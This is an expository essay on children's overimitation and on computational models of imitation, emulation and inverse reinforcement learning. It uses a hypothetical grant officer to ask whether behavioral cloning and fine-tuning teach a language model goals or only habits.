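Lyons, Young and Keil named this behavior overimitation in 2007. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, children can pick out the useless actions, and may call them "silly", but go on copying them even when told not to. They therefore don't seem to copy out of simple confusion. After watching an adult twist a useless pin 16 times, one three-year-old twisted it 161 times. Five-year-olds overimitate more consistently than three-year-olds, although they presumably understand boxes better. *Evidence for a dual-process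 account of over-imitation* (2021) adds that researchers have found the behavior in adults and in several cultures.

### Three explanations of overimitation

Lyons and colleagues thought that children copy useless actions because they automatically and mistakenly assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object helps to make it work. In support, they found that four-year-olds did not copy useless actions that broke the basic physical rule that one thing has to touch another to affect it. The choice of tool also seems to matter. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) cites an experiment with a reward inside a bottle. Children were less likely to copy a useless action when the adult did it with a piece of string and then used a different tool, a hooked pipe-cleaner, for the useful one. When an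 adult uses one tool for both, children may think the useless action is useful because the tool is.

A 2012 study by Ben Kenward found that preschoolers copied actions they had already discovered were unnecessary, so a mistake about causes can't be the whole explanation for the copying.

Children may also copy to get along with the adult. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes this as a deep motivation to belong to a group. In a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank, four-year-olds saw one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. The children used fewer useless steps when the efficient adult handed them the container. As Király and colleagues point out, they still used some, so they weren't only trying to please whoever was there. The dual-process study found that children copied kind and unkind adults equally at first,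 and came to prefer the kind one only after they learned that the task had more than one solution. Wanting to be like someone may influence children more once they know there is a choice.

The third explanation is that children think they are learning a norm, the proper way to do something. Much of what adults do, such as clinking glasses before drinking, makes no physical sense to a child, who has to copy it to learn the custom. When asked why they included the useless steps, children say things like "I had to do it the way they did it". They also protest when someone else leaves a step out, even after seeing that the task works without it. These protests are good evidence for the norm explanation, because a child who has seen the shortcut work has little reason to think the step is necessary, and wanting to be like the adult doesn't obviously explain objecting to what someone else does.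 But norms don't explain why it should matter whether an action touches the object, and more than one of these explanations may be true.

A child who copies needless steps may want the reward but misunderstand the box, want to be like the adult, or want to do the job properly. All three goals would lead to the same steps, so experimenters have to change the situation to tell them apart, for example by letting the child find out that a step is useless or by changing who hands over the box.

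### A learner that sees only the actions

Whether or not infants reason about unused alternatives, a learner that wants to infer goals has to take them into account. A simple calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose an observer of the head touch starts out 90% sure that the adult only wants the light on, and gives a 10% chance that she specifically wants to use her head. An adult who wants to use her head always does. One who only wants the light uses her head every time her hands are occupied, but only 2% of the time when they are free. If the observer sees a head touch with free hands, the probability that she wants to use her head becomes

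(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

If her hands are occupied, the probability stays at 10%, because she would be equally likely to use her head with either goal. If an observer can't see her hands and thinks they are equally likely to be free or occupied, the probability rises to about 18%.

Seeing the action repeated doesn't necessarily help the observer infer her goal. If her hands were either free throughout or occupied throughout, and the observer doesn't know which, even 200 head touches leave the probability at about 18%. The observer can conclude that her hands must have been occupied if she only wanted the light, but not which goal she had.

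The grant officer's 200 decisions could have the same problem, because the record doesn't show whether the officer was free to choose. If the donor would pay only for clinics, the choices are almost no evidence of what the officer wanted. A model fine-tuned on them might still recommend clinics when the donor sets no such condition, much as an infant who never noticed the blanket might copy the head touch.

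Needless steps cause a similar problem. Suppose the officer phoned the district health office before approving each clinic. The call may have prevented mistakes, been a courtesy or been required by the foundation. A record of the officer's actions wouldn't show which, so a model couldn't learn from it alone when to drop the call. The foundation could make the record more useful by adding which options the officer was allowed to fund, what the officer knew at the time and which steps the rules required. It would also need to include some decisions made under different constraints.

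## Computational models of imitation and emulation

To turn an explanation such as "the infant worked out what the adult was trying to do" into a program, a researcher has to specify details it leaves out, including what the learner knows, which goals it considers and how much effort it will spend on them. Several groups have written such programs, some to reproduce the experiments on children and apes and others to explain what adults do when they watch someone choose. The programs also make it easier to compare imitation and emulation with the methods engineers use to train machines.

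### Three scores for every action

Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2009), in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, describe a simulated observer that sees one demonstration and then acts. It gives every available action three scores. QB reflects its own baseline preferences, which favor saving energy. QE measures how well the action leads to the final state of the demonstration, by any means. QI measures how well the action fits the intention that the observer infers. The observer takes the action with the highest weighted total:

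Q_out = λB·QB + λE·QE + λI·QI

The three weights are positive and add up to 1. An observer with a high λB ignores the demonstration, one with a high λE is a result emulator, and one with a high λI imitates, in the sense of adopting the demonstrator's intention.

To infer the demonstrator's intention, the program lists the possible goals, calculates how likely each is to produce the demonstrated behavior, and picks the one most likely to produce it. If several goals tie, it picks one at random. This calculation is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A goal can be a state, such as the lamp being on, or an action done for its own sake, such as touching the lamp with the head.

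Lopes and colleagues illustrate the scores with a world that has only two states, X and Y. Actions A and B both lead from X to Y. The demonstrator uses A, but the observer finds B easier.

| Score | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline preference (QB) | 0 | 1 |
| Observed effect (QE) | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred intention (QI) | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total (Q_out) | λE + λI | λB + λE |

The intention score favors A because the demonstrator could have used B and didn't, which makes "reach Y using A" a more likely goal than just "reach Y". λE appears in both totals, so it cancels, and the observer copies A whenever λI is greater than λB. If A worked only 90% of the time, its effect score would fall to 0.9, and the observer would copy A only if λI exceeded λB + 0.1·λE, enough to make up for both the extra effort and the lower chance of success.

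### What the model reproduces

Lopes and colleagues simulated three of the experiments on children and apes, running each condition 1,000 times. They held λB at 0.2 and gradually moved the remaining weight from the effect to the intention.

The first was the toy mouse that hops across a mat. Without a house, the simulated infant usually copied the hopping. With a house, it usually just put the mouse inside, unless λI was high. This matches what real infants did, except when λE was close to zero, because an observer that gives no weight to the result copies the hopping even when there is a house.

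For the head touch, the researchers represented the blanket by removing "use hand" from the adult's available actions. As in the original experiment, the simulated infant copied the head touch more often when the adult's hands were free, and this held at every value of λI above zero. Gergely and his colleagues had suggested that infants think the head must offer some advantage, but the simulated infant behaved this way without making that inference. It also didn't have to conclude that the adult wanted the light on, because an intention to touch the panel was enough.

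The third simulation modeled the two puzzle boxes. With the opaque box, the observer didn't know that it could get the reward without the first step, so it always copied both steps. With the clear box, it knew this and skipped the first step unless λI, the weight it gave to others' intentions, was high. On this account, children and chimpanzees could have the same mechanism and differ only in that weight.

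One formula fits all three experiments, which is impressive, but this is a fairly weak test because the researchers set the weights by hand and wrote into the program what the observer knew about each situation. As built, the model would probably get one later result wrong. It predicts that infants will copy the head touch less when they know the adult's hands are unavailable, but most infants who had got used to the blanket beforehand copied it anyway. The model also can't learn new actions and doesn't explain why children would care so much about intentions.

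In a fourth simulation, Lopes and colleagues set λE to zero, so the observer gave no weight to the result, and gradually moved weight from saving energy to the inferred intention. As the weight shifted, the observer first did nothing, then turned on the lamp with its hand, and finally used its head. When it used its hand, it looked just like a result emulator, but it was only copying as much of the demonstration as its preference for saving energy allowed. A test in which a learner reaches the same end by an easier method therefore doesn't prove that the learner is emulating.

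The rule and the two goals fit the grant officer's record about equally well, so the program would have to choose among them at random.

### Watching someone with different tastes

When an observer wants the same thing as the demonstrator, copying the demonstrator's choices and inferring their goal usually lead to the same choice. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) used food to separate the two. Forty-three adults watched a player choose between slot machines, two at a time from a set of three. The machines gave out the same three foods with different probabilities, and the participants never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials, the participants chose for themselves, knowing they would be asked to eat a food that one of their choices had produced.

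Before this, the participants had learned the player's tastes, which were similar to their own in one session and opposite in the other. (The players were computer programs, but all the participants believed they were people.) Anyone who simply copied a player with opposite tastes would tend to win the food they liked least.

The researchers also tested an imitation model that could reverse by avoiding whatever the dissimilar player chose. Inverse reinforcement learning still explained almost every participant's choices better. Reversal alone should make people choose their best machine less often and their worst one more often with the dissimilar player, without affecting the middle one. Instead, participants chose their best machine about equally often with both players. With the dissimilar player, they chose the middle machine less often and the worst one more often.

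So people can learn more from someone's choices than which choices to repeat. But these participants didn't have to infer the player's goals, because the researchers had already taught them the player's tastes. The participants used those tastes to work out what the machines gave. To infer a goal, they would instead have to use knowledge of the machines to work out the player's tastes, and an observer who knew neither would have a much harder problem.

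### When people copy and when they infer

Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, give the example of a traveler who can't read a menu. The traveler can order whatever the people ahead in line ordered, or try to work out what each of them wanted and follow someone with similar goals. The essay comments on an experiment that tested when people use each strategy.

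The experiment in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019) again used three slot machines, which gave out red, green and blue tokens. Only one color was worth money at any time. The participants could see how likely each machine was to produce each color, but only the player they were watching knew which color was valuable. On each trial one machine was unavailable, and the unavailable machine kept changing.

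For example, suppose green is valuable, and the chance of a green token is 20% on the left machine, 5% on the middle one and 75% on the right one. If the right machine is unavailable, the player picks the left. If the participant then chooses between left and right, a participant who copies the player picks the left machine, but one who has worked out that green is valuable picks the right. Seeing one choice may not be enough to work this out, since the left machine might also have been a better source of red than the middle one.

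The researchers made copying less useful in some blocks by changing which color was valuable five times instead of once. In other blocks, they made inference harder by giving the machines more similar mixtures of colors. They tested two groups of 30 people and preregistered their analysis methods before testing the second.

The best of the planned models combined both strategies and gave more weight to whichever was making more reliable predictions. The table shows how often three of the models correctly predicted the choices of participants whose data had not been used in fitting.

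| Model | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the valuable color | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Copying recent choices | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Shifting between the two | 76.5% | 74.9% |

In the first group, the estimated weight on inference averaged 60% when the valuable color changed often and the machines were easy to tell apart, and 47% when the color was stable and the machines were similar. The corresponding averages in the second group were 55% and 43%. The change is reliable but modest, and people seem to have mixed the two strategies in every condition.

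These averages also hide differences between people. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), a follow-up with more than 1,000 online participants, found that some mainly imitated, some mainly emulated, some mixed the two and some didn't learn at all. Gonzalez and Chang question whether models built for such a specific task will apply to ordinary social life, where people also adapt to each other.

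In some tasks, people don't seem to infer goals at all. In experiments by Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, participants chose between two symbols that won or lost points, and sometimes saw another player's choice but not its outcome. The best explanation was that they treated the other player's choice of a symbol as if it were a reward:

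new value = old value + α × (1 − old value)

If the learning rate α is 0.3 and the symbol starts with a value of 0, seeing another player choose it three times raises its value to 0.30, then 0.51, then about 0.66. The learner comes to value the symbol without any theory about why the other player chose it. This model did better than inverse reinforcement learning when the other player was skilled, and did so again in a third experiment with 302 people. Participants mostly ignored unskilled players.

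The task probably explains the difference from the food experiment. Everyone in Najar's experiments wanted points, so participants had little to gain from working out what the other player wanted. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports a similar pattern in what people choose to teach. Participants more often passed on procedures when the environment was stable, and information about causes and valuable outcomes when it kept changing.

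Copying goals isn't always better than copying actions, though. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023), in *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, point out that a learner who copies goals can copy the wrong one. In their simulations, this happens when the person being observed has copied an action that no longer works, and the learner mistakes the action's bad outcome for the goal.

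### Copying by a learner that can plan

A learner may also acquire something like a demonstrator's values without inferring them. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners searching for rewards in a grid of 100 squares with walls. An expert was present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten. Some learners followed the expert, while others gave extra value to the actions they saw it take. Within each group, some also learned where each move led and used this to plan.

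Learners that followed the expert but couldn't plan did well until the expert left, then did worse than learners that had never had an expert. Those that followed the expert and could plan kept improving and eventually did best. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the learners that could plan recovered. Most of the learners that had watched the expert also came to value actions more like the expert did, especially near the rewards.

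The learners collected rewards themselves, and these were the same rewards that the expert was after, so their goal of collecting rewards came from the simulation rather than from copying. The expert helped them find out where the rewards were and how to reach them. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trained on the grant officer's decisions receives no reward when a clinic saves a child, so these simulations don't show that it would come to pursue that outcome. They do suggest that the effects of copying depend heavily on the learner's prior knowledge, which is extensive in a pretrained language model.

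### Matching the terms to machine learning

*Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) links the distinction between imitation and emulation in primates to how machines learn from demonstrations. It presents inverse reinforcement learning as a method for learners that need to infer the demonstrator's objective. The table extends this comparison, using the grant officer as an example.

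| Social learning | Closest machine learning method | What the method fits | A learner trained on the officer's work might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | Behavioral cloning | The action taken in each situation | Recommend clinics in familiar cases |
| Result emulation | State matching | The situations that the demonstrator reaches | Find some way to get clinics built |
| Goal emulation | Inverse reinforcement learning, then planning | A reward function that explains the actions | Switch to nets, if it inferred the right goal |
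| Affordance learning | Learning a model of the environment | What each action leads to | Predict how many lives a clinic would save |

State matching is possible even when nobody has recorded the demonstrator's actions. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) includes data that show only how one situation changed into the next, so the learner has to find actions that produce the same changes. Such a learner can be trained with a second program, called a discriminator. *Swarm Behavior Cloning* (2024) explains that the discriminator is trained to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's, while the learner is trained to make them hard to distinguish. The discriminator usually receives both situations and actions. If it receives only the situations, the learner can use different actions from the expert's as long as they lead to the same situations.

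Copying actions takes the least computation of these methods because the learner doesn't have to test one possible reward function after another. But according to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, the copier can't do better than the people it copies or generalize to situations it hasn't seen. The second limitation is less clear for a language model because of its pretraining.

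### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious problem is that machine learning and psychology use "imitation" differently. In machine learning, "imitation learning" covers the first three methods in the table. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) divides it into behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, so a method that infers goals also counts as imitation. The module that Lopes and colleagues call imitation uses inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioral cloning doesn't require the learner to understand an action's purpose, so it is closer to mimicry than to imitation in the psychologists' strict sense.

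The meaning of "emulation" also varies. Charpentier and her colleagues use the word for inferring goals, which Tomasello's chimpanzees didn't have to do. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review of brain research, uses it for learning from the rewards other people receive.

The methods don't fit these categories perfectly either. A result emulator reproduces only the outcome, but a state-matching learner may try to reproduce every situation the demonstrator passed through, including detours. If it watched an adult's hand slip off a dumbbell, it would match the adult best by letting its own hand slip too, whereas the children in Meltzoff's experiment pulled the dumbbell apart.

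Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal, but a learner can infer a goal without adopting it. Collette's participants knew which foods the dissimilar player wanted, and used that knowledge to get the foods they themselves liked. Similarly, a language model might correctly predict what would please the grant officer but not choose it when making its own recommendation. Some algorithms called inverse reinforcement learning don't produce an explicit goal. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, a study in which people inferred the preferences of virtual predators, notes that modern versions typically learn only a policy.

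A child also has to translate an adult's movements into those of a smaller body. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes the general problem of finding which of the observer's actions correspond to the demonstrator's. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they can produce the same words as the person they learn from. They can therefore copy the form of someone's work unusually easily, so a close resemblance in style is weak evidence of shared goals.

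The most serious problem is that "mimicry" and "goal emulation" describe what a learner has understood, while "behavioral cloning" names a training method. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) describes work that treats cloning and the discriminator methods as one family, in which each method reduces a different measure of the gap between learner and expert. The measure determines what counts as success in training, but a learner may be able to succeed in more than one way. A child rewarded only for twisting a lid exactly as an adult did might learn the movement alone, or might also realize that the adult wanted the jar open. So supervised fine-tuning is correctly called behavioral cloning, but we can't infer from the name whether the resulting model is a mimic.

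## What behavioral cloning selects for and what it leaves open

Behavioral cloning uses no information about a person except their recorded actions. But what the model learns also depends on which situations the record covers and on what the model had learned before, so the common conclusion that cloning can teach only behavior is too strong.

### The objective

For a record of M decisions, in which the person took action aⱼ in situation sⱼ, cloning minimizes the same average loss as supervised fine-tuning:

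average loss = (1/M) × Σ −log π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

Santana derives this formula from the probability that the policy would choose the recorded actions. If the decisions are independent, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and adding the minus sign means that maximizing the probability minimizes the loss. The independence assumption is only a convenience, because people's decisions usually depend on their earlier ones.

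*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the policy with the lowest loss when a policy can have separate probabilities for every situation. Each action's probability is the share of times the demonstrator took it in that situation. If an officer faced the same choice ten times and picked the clinic nine times, the policy would pick the clinic 90% of the time. For a situation that never occurs in the record, all probabilities give the same loss, and the formula makes every action equally likely by default.

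The solution can also be wrong about situations the record does cover. If the officer would pick something other than a clinic 1% of the time, there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that 200 decisions include only clinics. The best-fitting policy would then never pick anything else. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that gaps like this can keep a cloned policy from matching the demonstrator even after reinforcement learning, because the policy never tries the actions it needs.

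A language model uses the same parameters to produce all of its outputs, so training it on clinics also changes what it does when the prompt mentions nets. The loss doesn't determine what that change will be.

### The argument that cloning teaches only behavior

The argument that cloning teaches only behavior starts from the fact that the loss depends only on a model's outputs. Many internal procedures would produce the same outputs on the training cases, so the loss can't favor the one that contains the person's goal.

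Behavioral cloning trains only on outputs, but outputs can include reasons. If the officer wrote a memo before each decision, the model would have to predict the memo and then the decision that follows from it. The reasons would then affect the loss, though the model might still learn to write convincing memos for choices it would have made anyway.

Many procedures fit any given record. A model could maximize lives saved per dollar in every recorded case and then fund opera houses from next January. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that generalizes this point. If every possible pattern is equally likely, no method of extrapolating from data is better on average than any other. A learner that generalizes well must therefore already favor some patterns over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A varied record can still rule out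 most of the plausible procedures.

The conclusion is the weak part. If the loss can't favor the goal over the habit, it can't favor the habit over the goal either. Something else has to decide between them, such as the design of the network, the way the optimizer searches or what the model learned in pretraining. So cloning guarantees only behavior, but it may teach more. (Under some assumptions, fitting a policy this way even amounts to inferring a reward function.)

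### What one informative decision is worth

An observer can't use the officer's record to choose between explanations that make it equally likely. Suppose the observer starts out 60% sure that the officer follows a rule of funding clinics, 30% sure that the goal is to save the most lives per dollar, and 10% sure that it is to please the board. Suppose also that under each explanation, the officer had a 98% chance of choosing a clinic in every recorded case. After seeing 200 clinics chosen, the observer applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying all three probabilities by the same number, 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018, and then rescaling them to add up to 100%. They are still 60%, 30% and 10%.

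Then nets become cheaper per life saved, and the officer chooses nets. That choice has a probability of 0.05 under the rule, 0.9 under the life-saving goal and 0.1 under the goal of pleasing the board. The probability of the life-saving goal becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.31 ≈ 0.87

| Account | At the start | After 200 clinics | After one choice of nets |
|---|---|---|---|
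| Rule: fund clinics | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Goal: most lives per dollar | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Goal: please the board | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

If the officer later chose vaccines when they saved the most lives, and the likelihoods were the same as before, the figure would rise to about 0.99.

The starting probabilities here are invented. A language model's would come mostly from its earlier training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that this training carries over inconsistently to rules it described but never demonstrated.

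Fine-tuning also doesn't work quite like this observer. The choice of nets adds 3.00 (−log 0.05) to the total loss of a model that follows the rule and 0.11 (−log 0.9) to the total loss of a model with the life-saving goal. The difference, 2.89, is the logarithm of 18, the factor by which the choice favors the goal over the rule, so the total loss contains the same evidence. But averaged over 201 decisions, the difference is only about 0.014, and a large network could remove it by memorizing one exception. Repeating the choice in the data would give it more weight but also make it easier to memorize.

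### When a goal predicts better than a list of habits

The argument is much less convincing if the record is varied. If it covered clinics, nets and vaccines over many years of changing prices, a list of habits would need a new entry for almost every combination, while "save the most lives per dollar" would cover them all. A learner that favors simple solutions might then arrive at the goal because it is the shortest accurate summary of the record. With the original 200 decisions, the same learner would favor "fund clinics" because it is shorter than the goal.

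*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of competition in small transformers, the type of network that language models use. In one task, each training sequence listed the colors of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model had to predict the next color. It could memorize the urns and work out which one it was seeing, or it could estimate the mixture from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Models trained on few urns behaved as if they had memorized them, and models trained on many used the general method. With intermediate numbers of urns, models often started with the general method and shifted toward memorizing as training continued.

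Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a formula for the log odds that a model memorizes:

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss, and ΔK is how much more complex memorizing is. More training increases the first term, and more urns increase the second because the list to memorize gets longer. With three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the models' outputs in this task and two others.

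This supports the reply but also suggests a danger for fine-tuning. Wider networks memorized more, and a foundation that repeatedly trains a very large model on 200 decisions roughly meets the conditions under which the formula predicts memorization. The tasks were artificial, and the models had no pretraining.

Vafa and colleagues found contrary evidence. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits from many solar systems until it accurately predicted planets' positions, even in systems it had never seen. One compact law, Newton's law of gravitation, had generated all the data. When they fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, its predictions were badly wrong and implied different laws for different samples of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that gravitational forces had not appeared in the model's internal representations even after training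 on 20 billion tokens.

So a model can predict varied data very well without learning the simple law behind it, though the task here may not have required the law. The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately from their elliptical shapes before anyone knew about gravitational force. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so geometry was enough to predict their orbits too. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike when the legal next moves were the same. The training task was to predict legal moves, which required little other information about the board.

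To reveal the officer's goal, the record has to include situations where the possible goals would lead to different choices. New districts and new prices would make the record more varied but no more informative if the clinic was always the cheapest way to save a life.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers who used cloning to control robots and vehicles worried less about goals than about the practical problem that a policy's actions affect the situations it faces next. If a cloned driver drifts toward the edge of the road, it reaches a position that a careful demonstrator never recorded, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

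Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a simple way to see why. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of a task with H steps, and never recovers from its first one. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it ruins the remaining H − t + 1 steps, including step t. Adding these up gives the average number of steps lost:

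| Chance of a mistake per step | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.53 | 37 |

In the first row, the policy loses about 90 times as many steps when the task is ten times as long. A policy that recovered immediately would lose only 0.1 steps on the longer task.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while it practices. A learner that is told how actions change the situation can do better. That seems relevant to goals, since a learner given both the goal and this information could plan its way back from a situation nobody had demonstrated.

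The officer's grants are mostly separate decisions, so a mistake in one would have little effect on the next. A mistake would matter more in a ten-year building program, or in a long piece of writing, where everything the model has written becomes part of the input for the next token.

Recent work suggests that compounding errors don't explain all of cloning's failures. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated tasks for a robot arm, with computer-generated demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Park and Levine also cite an experiment in which a policy that chose at every step, using slightly out-of-date information, did as well as one that committed in advance.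 This suggests that the advantage of committing doesn't come from making fewer choices and so having fewer chances for error.

They also found that task success often kept rising while the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse. Held-out loss therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well a policy performs the task, let alone what it has learned about the demonstrator's goal.

### Learning the wrong cue

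de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a failure that more information can make worse. Imagine a camera that records both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an excellent predictor of braking in the recordings, because drivers usually brake for several frames in a row. A cloned policy may therefore learn to brake when the light is on. On the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is still off.

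As evidence, de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. One policy received only the current view, and another also received the car's recent path. The policy with the recent path predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other policy did and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot.

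If a clerk adds a site-visit form to every application after an officer approves it, a model trained on the completed files could learn to approve only applications that have the form. It would match the officer's decisions on held-out files perfectly but reject every new application, because new applications don't have the form yet.

De Haan and colleagues' solution is to intervene. A researcher can turn the light on or off and ask the expert what to do, or let several candidate policies drive and see which does best. Both methods create situations in which the real cause and the misleading cue no longer occur together.

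Larger models and datasets may also reduce the problem. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) first tested small networks on a toy version of the brake-light example and found that deeper ones were quicker to learn to brake for the obstacle. They then trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games, using a dataset of more than 8,300 hours of human play. To see what the models relied on, they replaced some screen images with images from other scenes and measured how much the predicted key presses changed. Larger models generally relied more on the screen and less on their own previous key presses, and so did models with more data, except when data were very scarce.

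A model can rely on the right cues without having the player's goal. In one maze in the game Quake, a player has to press three red buttons to unlock a door. The models consistently failed to press all three unless they were given the instruction "press the red button", which raised their success rate substantially. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button differs only slightly from what the human players did. The loss weights a step by how often it occurs and how hard it is to predict, not by how much the outcome depends on it.

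Scale also doesn't help if the record omits the real cause of a person's actions. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), simulated robots had to get through mazes under disturbances such as wind, which had also influenced the expert's actions. When the pattern of disturbances changed, every method that ignored this hidden influence fell to nearly 0% success, while most of the methods that adjusted for it kept much more of their performance. A donor's unrecorded condition that all the money go to clinics would be a similar hidden influence on the officer.

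### Does fine-tuning only memorize?

With language models, the argument about cloning is now mostly a comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training favors those that score well. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) describes an influential 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues, who used an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They concluded that models trained with supervised fine-tuning tend to memorize their examples, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalize. *Reasoning Before Translation* also found reinforcement learning better for translating legal texts.

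Some of the difference seems to come from how researchers ran the comparisons. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 math solutions that included long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the models were much better at math but not consistently better at anything else. Performance on other subjects often fell at first and then recovered with further training. After eight passes, a model with 14 billion parameters had improved on science and coding questions, although it had trained only on math:

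| Training data | Graduate-level science | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 38% |
| Math solutions without the long reasoning | 48% | 40% |
| Math solutions with the long reasoning | 63% | 55% |
| Reasoning from a simple arithmetic game | 53% | 44% |

The two sets of math solutions had the same problems and final explanations, so the long reasoning accounted for most of the difference. It included habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. This somewhat supports recording a person's reasons as well as their choices.

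Weaker models trained on the same data gained little and tended to write longer answers. They seem to have copied the look of careful reasoning without the parts that make it work, which is close to what psychologists call mimicry. The effects on the stronger models were mixed, since those models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had received different amounts of data. In their set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each math problem, while fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they increased the fine-tuning data to about 138,000 attempts to match, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on reasoning outside math. It did better still when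 90% of the examples came from a version of the same model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from a larger model.

The larger datasets also contained more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. Hou and colleagues found that models trained on these datasets used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. This fits the view that fine-tuning generalizes because of variety in the training data.

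These results are good evidence against the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorize. They are weaker evidence about goals, because the goal in every example and nearly every test was a correct answer. An officer's goal is harder to learn from examples, since another officer with the same record might have wanted something else.

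## Inferring goals by inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the officer's choices, rather than fitting a policy to them. A reward function assigns situations or actions a numerical score that represents what the officer wants. But many reward functions explain the same choices, and some of this ambiguity remains however many choices the algorithm is given.

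### A reward that fits any behavior

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for an agent that acts optimally. The algorithm receives the agent's policy, or a sample of its behavior, and a description of what each action leads to. It must find a reward function under which this behavior is optimal.

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. An officer who cares about nothing could have funded 200 clinics or 200 opera houses. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, which rules out the zero reward.

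But the rule works badly when people make mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the rule requires the person's behavior to be clearly better than every alternative under a single reward function. A driver who takes the highway on Monday and a slower back road to the same destination on Tuesday hasn't clearly favored either route.

### Maximum-entropy inference

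Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with mistakes by using probabilities. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and assume that drivers take better routes more often:

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f lists the route's features, θ gives a weight for each feature, and θ · f is the route's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a driver has only two routes, with rewards of −10 and −12, the better one is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other, so the driver takes it about 88% of the time.

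The algorithm finds the weights in four steps:

1. Start with any set of weights.
2. Calculate how much of each feature a driver with these weights would accumulate on average. To do this, the algorithm works backward from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forward from the start to get how often the driver would use each road.
3. Compare these averages with the real drivers' averages. If the real drivers used 6 miles of interstate per trip and the calculation gives 4, raise the weight on interstate miles.
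4. Repeat until the averages match.

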